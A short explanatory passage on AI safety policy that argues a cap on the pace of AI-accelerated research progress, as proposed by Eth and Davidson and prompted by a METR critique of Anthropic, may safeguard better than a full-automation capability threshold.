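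A threshold can also distract from what happens before it is reached. METR criticised Anthropic's risk argument for overlooking the possibility that AI substantially accelerates research before it can do all of it. For this reason, a limit on the pace of progress may be a better safeguard than a test for full automation. Eth and Davidson suggest that companies commit to keeping software progress below some multiple of its recent pace, such as five times, unless they have specific protections in place. To enforce such a limit, someone would have to keep measuring how much compute it takes to reach several fixed levels of performance, because a new method can save far more compute at one level than at another.
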